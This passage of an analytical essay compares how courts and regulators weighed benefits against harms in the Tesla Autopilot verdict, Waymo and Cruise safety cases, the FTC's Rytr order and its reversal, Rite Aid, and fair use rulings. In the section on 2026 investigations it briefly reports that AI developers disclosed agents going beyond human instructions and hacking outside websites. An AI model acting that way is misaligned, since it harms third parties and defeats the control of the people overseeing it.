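The comparison is also flawed because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. In an invented example, drivers have one crash per million miles on highways and four on other roads, with or without Autopilot. If 90 percent of Autopilot miles but only 40 percent of other miles are on highways, the overall rate is 1.3 crashes per million miles with Autopilot and 2.8 without it. Autopilot then seems to cut the crash rate by more than half, although it prevents no crashes. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted Tesla's published figures for road type and found that most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

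The safety benefit was "hotly disputed at trial", according to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). Tesla gave no crash rate when it argued in a later motion that its design was sound. It said that any safety feature, "from the seatbelt on up", may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others.

The plaintiffs wanted Tesla to restrict Autopilot, not remove it, so even perfect fleet-wide figures would not have answered their claim. The relevant comparison was between the crash rate on roads like Card Sound Road with Autopilot available and the rate if Tesla had blocked it there. Tesla addressed this comparison when it argued that geofencing would deprive drivers of a safety aid and slow its collection of data. But it gave no numbers, and relied on the plaintiffs' burden to show that geofencing would make driving safer overall.

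### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. It valued the injuries at $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. An earlier Californian jury had found no defect in Autopilot after a driver's death, and Tesla's lawyer said then that its cars were "making the roads safer every day" (Fortune (2023)). Benavides was a bystander who had never agreed to any risk from Autopilot, whereas Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers.

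Jurors could have made this award while believing Tesla's claim that Autopilot saves lives on average, if they thought that Tesla should have locked out a driver with 23 strikeouts. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety, also emphasised the lack of road restrictions and the weak monitoring of drivers in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025).

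Judge Bloom upheld the whole award in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The court had apparently not decided the appeal by early December 2026. Tesla has meanwhile settled several other cases over fatal crashes.

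The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Florida normally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. If the court starts from the $129 million total, the cap is $387 million and the award falls within it. If it starts from Tesla's share of that total, the cap is about $128 million and the award exceeds it. Tesla also relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow a claim for punitive damages over a similar Autopilot crash, partly because the system met industry standards.

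On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed Tesla, asking the court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the cap. Their main argument, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), was that excessive punitive damages deter innovation that benefits society. Florida is itself suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, so it does not treat the benefits of innovation as a general answer to such claims.

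### Counted crashes: the evidence on Waymo

The best evidence on driverless cars concerns Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places, for the same kinds of vehicle and road, after adjusting for injuries never reported to the police.

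Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists. They had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions (uncertainty range 87 to 99 percent). They also had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, though there were so few that this estimate is much less certain. Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types the researchers compared.

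Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, so their study, like Tesla's report, comes from the company whose product it evaluates. It is better evidence because outsiders can repeat most of the calculation.

| | Tesla's Vehicle Safety Report | Waymo study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the maker's crash data | Tesla's own records | Reports that federal regulators require |
| What counts as a crash | A stricter definition for Teslas than for other cars | The same outcomes for both groups |
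| Roads | Autopilot's roads against roads in general | Matched by place and type of road |
| Outside check | None that Singer knew of | Peer review and public crash data |

Insurance records support the same conclusion. In 2024, Luigi Di Lillo of the insurer Swiss Re and colleagues, including Waymo staff, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims for human drivers. The driverless cars had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury. The reductions were nearly as large when the comparison was limited to people driving recent models with modern safety features.

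The evidence is limited because outsiders still depend on Waymo for the number of miles, and the study covered city streets in places with little snow. The study also cannot show how many deaths Waymo prevents, because deaths are too rare. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles that would take. Americans then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 275 million miles would bring about three deaths on average, and the chance of having none would be about 5 percent (e⁻³). A company would therefore have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars were at least as safe. By September 2025 Waymo had driven 127 million driverless miles.

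Tesla cannot rely on these results to defend Autopilot, because Waymo's cars do not need a person to stay alert. The plaintiffs in Benavides blamed Autopilot for failing to keep the driver alert.

### Cruise and the school buses

Regulators have not accepted a good average safety record as a defence to a specific fault. In 2023 Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, advertised that its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

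On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found the cars unsafe for public use and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the dragging at its first meeting with officials. Cruise disputed this account of the meeting, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service that December.

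Suspending the permits took every driverless Cruise car off California's roads, so the cars' average safety mattered more than it would in a claim about one design feature. If the cars were safer, some passengers went back to more dangerous ways of travelling. But the department needed honest reports from Cruise to know whether the cars were safer, and a company that withholds the worst part of a crash gives officials reason to doubt its safety figures.

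In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo after one of its cars drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. Austin's school district then reported 19 similar cases. Nobody had been hurt, and Waymo had much better evidence of average safety than Cruise. NHTSA pursued the fault anyway, and in December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, cited the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries but accepted that the cars should behave better around buses. Waymo could make the cars stop for buses without giving up any of its other safety gains.

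### Whether liability delays safer cars

A product that saves lives on average can still be defective, because under the marginal comparison a court asks only what the safer version would have cost. Airbags have saved tens of thousands of Americans, but in the 1990s their force killed many children and short adults. Regulators let manufacturers reduce the force and later required airbags that adjust to the person in the seat, even though the original design saved lives overall.

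A safer version of Autopilot seems to have been inexpensive to make. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla sent its cars an update that increased the warnings to drivers. Tesla did not dispute in court that this change was feasible. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, thought it would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would already have lost access to Autopilot that day. But the update came years after the crash, and under Florida law jurors judge a design by the technical knowledge of the time. Cummings also told jurors that other carmakers were already using geofencing before the crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025), although Tesla says only one model had it.

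Tesla replies that such verdicts will lead makers to abandon safety features and so "cost lives both now and in the long run". The claim has some support. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled what would happen if driverless cars went on sale when they were only 10 percent safer than human drivers. In most of their scenarios, this saved more lives than waiting until the cars were nearly perfect, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades. The people who die because of a delay cannot sue, since nobody can identify them.

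Liability also falls more heavily on the safer technology. In an invented example, a driverless fleet covers a billion miles a year and causes two deaths, where human drivers would have caused twelve. If the human drivers, many with little insurance, paid $200,000 for each death, they would pay $2.4 million in total. If the fleet's owner paid about $43 million for each death, which was Tesla's share of the compensation in Benavides, it would pay about $86 million.

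| | Deaths | Total paid | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 12 | $2.4 million | 0.2 cents |
| Driverless fleet, compensation only | 2 | $86 million | 8.6 cents |
| Driverless fleet, with punitive damages as in Benavides | 2 | $486 million | 48.6 cents |

The safer fleet pays far more in total because a company can afford damages that most drivers cannot. A taxi company that charges passengers several dollars a mile could absorb 8.6 cents a mile in damages, but 48.6 cents might keep it out of some cities. The argument about delay is therefore much stronger against punitive damages than against compensation. Florida also gives careful makers some protection by allowing punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

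A Florida bill to limit the liability of driver-assistance makers and allow punitive damages only in certain circumstances failed in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could bring it back. Legislators could make these limits depend on crash data that others can check, which would give makers a reason to collect the kind of evidence that Waymo has and that Tesla did not offer in defending Autopilot's design.

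## The FTC's order against Rytr, made and withdrawn

In Tesla's appeal, three state attorneys general argued that heavy punishment deters useful innovation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted on a similar concern in December 2025, when it cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI company. Rytr had sold a tool that turned a few words into a detailed customer review. The FTC had banned the tool a year earlier, after alleging that it gave the public no legitimate benefit. The facts were the same both times, and so was the unfairness test, which asks whether benefits to consumers or competition outweigh an injury.

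### The tool and the complaint

Rytr charged up to $29 a month for a writing assistant with 43 "use cases", such as emails, blogs and story plots. In April 2021 it added one for testimonials and reviews. The FTC's *Complaint*, published in September 2024, includes the example of a user who typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo". Rytr wrote a review as a delighted dog owner whose pup smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

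The FTC also had Rytr's records of how many reviews its subscribers generated. It counted 630 subscribers with more than 100 reviews each, 114 with more than 1,000 and 24 with more than 10,000. If the larger groups include the smaller ones, the 630 subscribers generated at least 380,000 reviews. One subscriber generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, about 1,260 a day. Rytr could offer up to three versions of each review, so the subscriber may have made only about 420 requests a day, but no honest customer would have that many purchases to review.

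The complaint did not identify any posted review that had been generated with Rytr. The commissioners presumed the injury from the tool's design and the volume of text it produced. They reasoned that the tool's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews, which would lead shoppers to waste money and take sales from honest businesses. They charged Rytr with supplying others with the means to deceive and with unfair conduct of its own.

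The majority wrote that the public gains nothing legitimate from a service that generates an unlimited number of false reviews. That is hard to dispute, but only because the majority assumed that the reviews are false. If the tool is a drafting aid that some people misuse, it may still benefit the public.

Rytr settled, so no judge ruled on either charge. The FTC's vote was 3–2, according to the National Law Review. The FTC's *Decision and Order* became final on 16 December 2024 and banned Rytr from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr could keep selling its other tools.

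Consumer Reports (2024) supported the case with evidence that shoppers rely heavily on reviews, and Truth in Advertising (2024) argued that fake reviews distort markets by rewarding dishonest firms. Both points are about fake reviews in general, so they show how much harm Rytr's drafts would do if they reached shoppers, but not whether they did. Critics, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected that the FTC was punishing a company for what its customers might do. In its replies, the FTC (2024) pointed to Rytr's heavy users and said it had not concluded that every company offering a review generator breaks the law.

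### The two dissents

The two Republican commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, addressed different parts of the case. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) dealt with unfairness. She called the harm speculative because the complaint assumed that users had posted drafts without correcting them. She asked why Rytr would have offered people several versions to compare if it meant them to post blindly.

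Holyoak also listed benefits that the majority had left out. The tool saved time. It might lead people to post honest reviews they would not otherwise have written, which would help other shoppers. Even a wrong draft could be useful, since a dog owner who reads that the shampoo reduced shedding might remember that shedding had increased, and say so. She had no example of anyone using Rytr this way, so the benefits she listed were as speculative as the injury. But the FTC has the burden of proof, so the lack of evidence on both sides counts against it.

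Another benefit Holyoak cited, the convenience of unlimited text across more than 40 tools, is weaker. The order did not affect Rytr's other tools, so subscribers kept nearly all of that convenience. Rytr had also stopped offering the review tool before the FTC announced the case. The order would therefore mainly have burdened other developers, who, as Holyoak pointed out, watch settlements and may drop products for fear that the FTC will act against them too.

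Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, disputed the charge that Rytr had supplied the means to deceive. That theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that sold shops clothing with false wool labels. Ferguson argued that it covers products with no real use except deception. If a product also has honest uses, he argued, its supplier is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will deceive people. Without that requirement, the makers of pencils and word processors would be liable too. He compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court allowed in 1984 because it had substantial lawful uses.

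He thought it too early to regulate AI aggressively because nobody really understood its potential, and he saw punishing a tool that helps people write as a threat to free speech. But he conceded that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had almost no legitimate use. His disagreement with the majority was therefore partly about how many people used the tool honestly, which neither side had investigated.

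A cap on the number of reviews might have met both concerns. Rytr's revenue of $3.8 million in the year to May 2023 implies at least 10,900 full-year subscriptions at the highest price, so the 630 heavy users were probably no more than about 6 percent of its paying customers. A limit of 100 reviews each would have affected only them, and someone reviewing their own purchases would rarely have reached it. Three consumer groups asked for something similar, urging the FTC to make Rytr restrict bulk requests in addition to the ban. The majority replied that the ban was broad enough. The dissenters thought it too broad but did not propose a cap either.

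### The reversal of December 2025

President Trump signed an executive order in January 2025 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In July, the White House released its AI Action Plan, which directed the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, setting aside the Rytr order was the agency's first action under the plan.

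The FTC cancelled the order on 22 December 2025. Its two commissioners by then were Ferguson, now its chairman, and Mark Meador, both Republicans. Rytr agreed to the cancellation but had not petitioned for it, and Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* calls such a step extremely rare. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites no new facts about Rytr and is based on the two commissioners' rereading of the 2024 complaint.

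| In the 2024 complaint | The 2024 majority's view | The commissioners' view in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool wrote detailed reviews quickly and with little effort | It made fake reviews easy to produce | It helped users write |
| Some subscribers generated thousands of reviews | Fakes were likely to flood the market | Rytr was not shown to know that anyone published them |
| No posted review | Injury was likely anyway | The FTC had not adequately alleged any injury |
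| Little or no legitimate use | No benefit to weigh | A bare assertion without evidence |

Ferguson and Meador wrote that the complaint acknowledged a legitimate use, "creating an editable first draft of a review". In the paragraph they cited, the 2024 majority had said only that the tool produced genuine-sounding reviews quickly and easily, which it meant as a description of the danger. Ferguson and Meador also faulted the majority for having no empirical evidence that the tool lacked legitimate uses, but they offered none that people had used it honestly. The burden of proof meant that they did not legally need any, but the size of the benefit remains unknown.

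White House policy prompted the review and supplied part of the conclusion, but it had little effect on how the commissioners weighed the order's benefits and burdens. They first found that Rytr had broken no law. From that they inferred that the order gave consumers no benefit and so placed an undue burden on innovation. They did not estimate the burden or name a product that a developer had abandoned. The statute limits the agency's use of public policy to find a practice unfair, but it does not stop the agency from citing policy when it withdraws an order.

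The FTC cancelled the order, but its August 2024 rule still prohibits businesses from knowingly buying or selling fake reviews. Christopher Mufarrige, the agency's head of consumer protection, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

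### Rite Aid and the people it misidentified

In December 2023 the FTC had brought an unfairness case with much better evidence of injury. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The agency alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff acting on them followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of others or called the police. In one incident, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, a single watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days, so the alerts could not all have been for the same person.

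Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, accepting a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. No judge ruled on the allegations in this case either. But the FTC could point to particular customers whom store employees had humiliated, and the harm came from Rite Aid's own system and staff, whereas a review generated by Rytr could hurt a shopper only if a subscriber posted it.

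Retailers can claim benefits from using facial recognition to catch thieves, as Bunnings did in Australia. The FTC did not have to deny such benefits in its case against Rite Aid, because it mainly objected to missing precautions. It alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy, had used poor-quality images and had not trained staff properly. Better images would have caught as many thieves with fewer false accusations. The five-year ban went further than these objections required, since it also prevented Rite Aid from running a more careful system.

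### Evidence, law or new commissioners

Rytr's order was easier to cancel than Rite Aid's would have been, largely because the evidence was weaker. The FTC had investigated Rytr and obtained its records, but still could not produce one false review that a shopper might have read. If Rytr had fought the case, the FTC might well have lost for that reason. On this view, the 2025 commissioners only recognised a weakness that had been there from the start. But the case was stronger than they suggested. The statute also covers practices that are likely to cause injury, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason to generate 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month. The FTC could have searched for some of those reviews online, but the complaint does not mention any attempt.

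The legal explanation is that the 2024 theory was unusual. The law firm Kelley Drye titled its article about the theory *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*. Ferguson cited decades of cases that required knowledge before a supplier of a neutral product became liable, and Holyoak objected to using settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject. If they were right, the FTC should never have issued the order. But the commissioners cited no change in statute or court rulings between the two decisions. Rytr might also have been liable under Ferguson's own test if the FTC had drafted the complaint differently, because a company whose records show such volumes arguably has reason to know what the customer is doing.

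The simplest explanation for the withdrawal is that the commission's membership changed. Three Democrats voted for the order and two Republicans dissented. Lina Khan, the former chair, then left, and the president dismissed the other two Democrats in March 2025. One of the dissenters became chairman and adopted the reasoning of the dissents, quoting his own. If the 2024 majority had stayed in office, the order would almost certainly have stood.

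This explains the reversal best, though it does not show that the reversal was wrong or that the White House dictated it. Ferguson and Holyoak wrote their objections before the 2024 election and ten months before the Action Plan, so the plan mostly explains the timing of the reversal. On the day of his dissent, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay, a company that had exaggerated what its "robot lawyer" could do. The Rite Aid vote helps little in comparing the two groups, because it was 3–0 and took place before either dissenter joined the agency.

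### The 2026 investigations

Under Ferguson, the FTC has since opened a much larger inquiry. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported on 30 September that the agency had confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In recent months, AI developers had disclosed that their agents had gone beyond human instructions and hacked outside websites. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the news came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House.

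On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports, from an unnamed source, that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency confirmed only that it was looking into potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

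None of this shows whether the FTC would allege unfairness, deception or both. Marketing materials suggest a deception claim, while records of incidents and safeguards could support either claim. The FTC had apparently filed no complaint by early December 2026, so nobody outside the agency knows what injury it would allege or what benefits it would count.

An unfairness case over the hacking would avoid two of Ferguson's objections in Rytr, because the incidents actually happened and were caused by the companies' own systems, not by customers misusing a neutral tool. The FTC would still have to show substantial injury to consumers, which is less obvious when the direct victim is a website owner. Some of the models were unreleased, so the companies could hardly claim that users were already benefiting from them. They could argue that testing leads to better products later, but the FTC could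 answer that it objected only to testing without secure containment.

The only public document that sets out a legal theory for AI companies' conduct bases that theory on deception. It is a policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026, under which developers probably deceive customers if they steer a model's answers towards undisclosed aims other than accuracy. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal does not identify a single deceived consumer. Ferguson had made a similar objection about Rytr. With a deception claim, the FTC would also not have to weigh a chatbot's benefits, just as the states suing OpenAI do not.

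Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). It also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). If the FTC demanded design changes on grounds of unfairness, its 1980 letter would require it to consider the effect on innovation, which Ferguson gave great weight in the Rytr case.

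## What the cases share and where they differ

The FTC condemned Rytr and later cleared it on the same facts and under the same test, so the wording of a test does not determine the outcome. The tests in data protection, copyright and product liability are also worded differently. Judges and regulators may still follow a common standard in practice, if the same features tend to decide cases in every field.

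The table compares thirteen outcomes. Anthropic and Rytr appear twice because each won once and lost once. The table omits disputes in which nobody weighed a benefit, such as Garcia and the Metropolitan Police case, and undecided ones such as the news publishers' suit against OpenAI.

| Case | Benefit claimed | Evidence for it | Harm and its evidence | Who had the burden | Comparison | Stage | Result for the defendant |
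|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, user posts (2025) | A regional AI assistant; European leadership in AI | Meta's own account; a recital to the AI Act | Use of posts without consent; certain, rated slight | Meta, to a low standard | Marginal for need, then total | Urgent proceedings | Won |
| Bunnings (2026) | Less theft and violence | Managers' testimony, theft figures, alerts | Scanning every customer; certain | Bunnings, to show a reasonable belief | Marginal | Tribunal review | Won on the main point |
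| Kmart (2025) | Less refund fraud | Small recorded savings | Scanning and storing every face; certain | Kmart | Marginal | Regulator's decision | Lost |
| South Wales Police (2020) | Arrests at public events | Results of two deployments | Scanning passers-by; certain, rated negligible | Police | Total, for each deployment | Appeal | Lost, because its rules were unclear |
| UpCodes (2026) | Free access to binding standards | The building codes themselves | Lost sales; unclear | UpCodes | Marginal | Preliminary injunction | Won |
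| ROSS (2026) | Access to justice, AI progress, national security | Argument without figures | Lost customers; some firms switched | ROSS | Marginal | Summary judgment, upheld on appeal | Lost |
| Anthropic, training (2025) | A system that writes new text | The judge's own assessment | Competing books; not counted as harm | Anthropic | Marginal | Summary judgment | Won |
| Anthropic, pirated library (2025) | The same | The same | Pirated copies; proved | Anthropic | Marginal | Summary judgment, then settlement | Lost |
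| Meta, training on books (2025) | Technology that licence fees would hold back | None that the judge accepted | Competing books; no evidence offered | Meta | Marginal | Summary judgment | Won |
| Tesla Autopilot (2025) | Lives saved on the road | Disputed crash figures | One death, one serious injury; proved | Plaintiffs | Marginal | Jury verdict, under appeal | Lost |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Catching shoplifters | Not tested | False accusations; alleged in detail | FTC | Marginal | Settlement | Lost |
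| Rytr (2024) | Faster writing of reviews | None | Fake reviews; presumed | FTC | Total, for the review tool | Settlement | Lost |
| Rytr (2025) | Editable first drafts | None | Fake reviews; not shown | FTC | Total, for the review tool | Order cancelled | Won |

Six defendants won without proving how large their wider benefits were. Waymo has far better figures on its benefits, but it still recalled its software after the school-bus incidents.

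### Four possible explanations

In these cases, specific benefits did not consistently do better than vague ones. UpCodes gave builders the standards they had to obey and won, while ROSS cited progress in AI and lost. But Kmart lost with a benefit as specific as fewer fraudulent refunds, and Anthropic won on training with one as broad as a new technology for writing. In Cologne, the judges counted the EU's aim of leading in AI in Meta's favor. Specificity matters mostly at the start of a GDPR case, because a company that cannot name a present interest loses before the court or regulator weighs the benefits against the harm.

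A better guide is whether the defendant had to do what the plaintiff complained of to produce the benefit. This test fits nine of the thirteen outcomes. UpCodes could not publish the law without copying it. The Tribunal accepted that only facial recognition could pick out known offenders as they entered a Bunnings store, and the Cologne court accepted that Meta needed its users' posts. Judge Alsup's two rulings on Anthropic differ in this respect, since training on a book requires copying it but does not require a pirated copy. ROSS could have written its own questions, Kmart could have checked receipts, Rite Aid could have used better photographs, and Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

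Four outcomes do not fit this explanation. Meta won even though Judge Chhabria thought it could pay for the books it trained on. South Wales Police lost although nobody proposed a less intrusive method. The commissioners did not ask in either Rytr decision whether a cap on the number of reviews would have preserved the benefit. The explanation is also a little too simple, because whether a benefit depends on an act is partly a legal question. Anthropic needed unlicensed copies only if authors had no right to charge for training. Judge Alsup held that they had no such right, but many authors dispute this.

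Whether the harm was proved or only feared accounts for the outcomes about as well. It also fits nine of them, if detailed allegations like those against Rite Aid count as proof. The authors suing Meta offered no evidence of dilution, ASTM could not show lost sales, and the FTC never pointed to a review that had been posted. Tesla's opponents could prove a death, and Thomson Reuters could name customers who had left. The clear exceptions are the first Rytr order, which presumed the harm, and the wins for Bunnings and for Meta in Cologne, where nobody doubted that the companies had used people's data without consent. In privacy cases the intrusion is usually certain, so the parties argue about how serious it is. South Wales Police fits only by coincidence, because the force lost for another reason.

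The stage a case had reached explains much less about who won. Meta in Cologne and UpCodes won in interim proceedings, where courts tend to leave things as they are when the evidence is incomplete. But Bunnings won after a full review, and Anthropic and Meta won on training at summary judgment. The stage is a better guide to how long a result will last. Tesla has appealed, ROSS has asked for a rehearing, and the order against Rytr lasted about a year.

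Which side carried the burden of proof does not predict who won, either. Defendants won five of the nine cases in which they carried it, and only one of the four in which their opponents did. Defendants lost most of those four partly because the FTC chooses its cases and companies often settle them. Of the four decision-makers, only the Tesla jury heard a contested case.

In eleven of the thirteen outcomes, defendants lost when an opponent could establish a harm that the benefit did not require, and won otherwise. The exceptions are South Wales Police and the 2024 Rytr order, which the FTC has since withdrawn. This is weak evidence of a common standard, because the cases are prominent ones rather than a random sample, the Tesla jurors gave no reasons, and anyone can fit a rule with two conditions to thirteen results that are already known. The news publishers' case will be a fairer test.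 If Judge Stein finds that ChatGPT cost the Times sales and that OpenAI could have licensed the newspaper's archive, then under this rule OpenAI should lose on the archive, however much its models help science.

### Larger counts of decisions

Legal scholars have coded much larger sets of fair use rulings. Barton Beebe's *An Empirical Study of U.S. Copyright Fair Use Opinions* (2008) examined 306 opinions from 1978 to 2005 and found that the purpose of the use and its effect on the market tracked the overall result much more closely than the other two fair use factors. Jiarui Liu's *An Empirical Study of Transformative Use in Copyright Law* (2019) covered decisions up to the start of 2017. In those decisions, the defendant won 94 percent of the time when the court found the use transformative and reached a final answer on fair use.

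The AI rulings follow this pattern so far. UpCodes, Anthropic and Meta persuaded judges that their use was transformative and won on that use, while ROSS did not and lost. Chhabria's view of dilution would break the pattern, because he expected developers to lose most cases even though he considered training highly transformative.

Neither count shows how judges reach their conclusions. A judge who had already decided that a use was fair would probably describe it as transformative, so the counts would look the same whether or not that description led to the decision. The copyright scholar David Nimmer argued in 2003 that judges often decide first and arrange the four factors afterwards. A public benefit mentioned in an opinion may therefore be a reason for the result or something added after the judge had reached it.

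Courts in different countries tend to decide proportionality cases at different steps. Niels Petersen's *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* (2013) observes that the final step, balancing, has little practical importance in the Canadian Supreme Court. That court decides most cases at the necessity step, which asks whether a less restrictive measure was available. Leon Trakman and colleagues counted its decisions from 1986 to 1997 and found the same pattern among the laws it struck down. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, wrote in 2007 that his own court more often decides at the balancing step. The AI cases look closer to the Canadian pattern, since most of them depended on whether an alternative was available. The Cologne ruling is an exception, because Meta passed the necessity step and the judges then weighed the competing interests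 at length.

### Identified and statistical victims

Sympathy could also influence the results. A court knows who the injured person is and what happened to them, but it usually sees the people who benefit only as a statistic. Lewinsohn-Zamir, Ritov and Kogut (2017), in *Law and Identifiability*, argue that this difference matters for law because judges ordinarily deal with identified people and legislators with unidentified ones. Judges and legislators may therefore reach different results on similar facts.

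Psychologists have mostly studied the effect through donations. In an experiment reported in Small and Loewenstein's *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003), some participants lost their money by lot and others could give up part of theirs to help. People gave more when the experimenters had already drawn the recipient's number than when they were about to draw it, although the givers learned nothing about the recipient in either case. If this finding is right, even an anonymous plaintiff has an advantage over future beneficiaries.

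In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people $5 to complete a survey and then invited them to donate to hungry people in Africa. Participants gave an average of $2.38 to an identified victim and $1.14 to statistical victims, according to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*. People who were taught about this discrepancy gave less to the identified victim and no more to statistical victims.

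Later research has cast serious doubt on the effect. *The identifiable victim effect*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, combined 41 results and found a correlation of 0.05, which means that identifying the victim explains about 0.25% of the variation in giving. The effect was reliable mainly for a single victim, under conditions such as seeing a photograph of a child in poverty.

Two large replications then found no such effect. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated an influential 2005 experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no support for the claim that a single identified victim attracts more help. According to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the study of hungry people and measured an effect of .000. The psychologist Gilad Feldman, who worked on both replications, reports that the effect in the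 meta-analysis also disappears after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results. One of the largest studies in the meta-analysis, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

Neither replication repeated the 2003 experiment with drawn numbers, and small donations are very different from a trial. Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, point out that earlier research dealt largely with donations or cases with undisputed facts. Experiments with judges suggest that who the person is matters more than whether the person is named. In *Heart Versus Head* (2015), Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie asked trial judges whether pasting a false visa into a genuine passport was forgery. Judges were more likely to say yes when the defendant worked for a criminal gang than when he was a father trying to help his sick daughter.

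The AI cases give little support to the theory that a named victim prevails. Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates are well known, but they lost to Meta because they had no evidence of harm to their sales. The judges in Bridges gave "very little weight" to a named man's loss when they compared it with the safety of people who could not be identified. The Tesla verdict fits the theory better, since the jury heard about a 22-year-old woman's death. But the plaintiffs also had the 23 strikeouts and Tesla's own manual as evidence, which could explain the verdict without sympathy.

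### Alexy's weight formula

The best-known attempt to show that judges can weigh rationally comes from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy. His basic rule is that the more a measure damages one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, expresses this as a formula:

*W* = (*I*₁ × *A*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *A*₂ × *R*₂)

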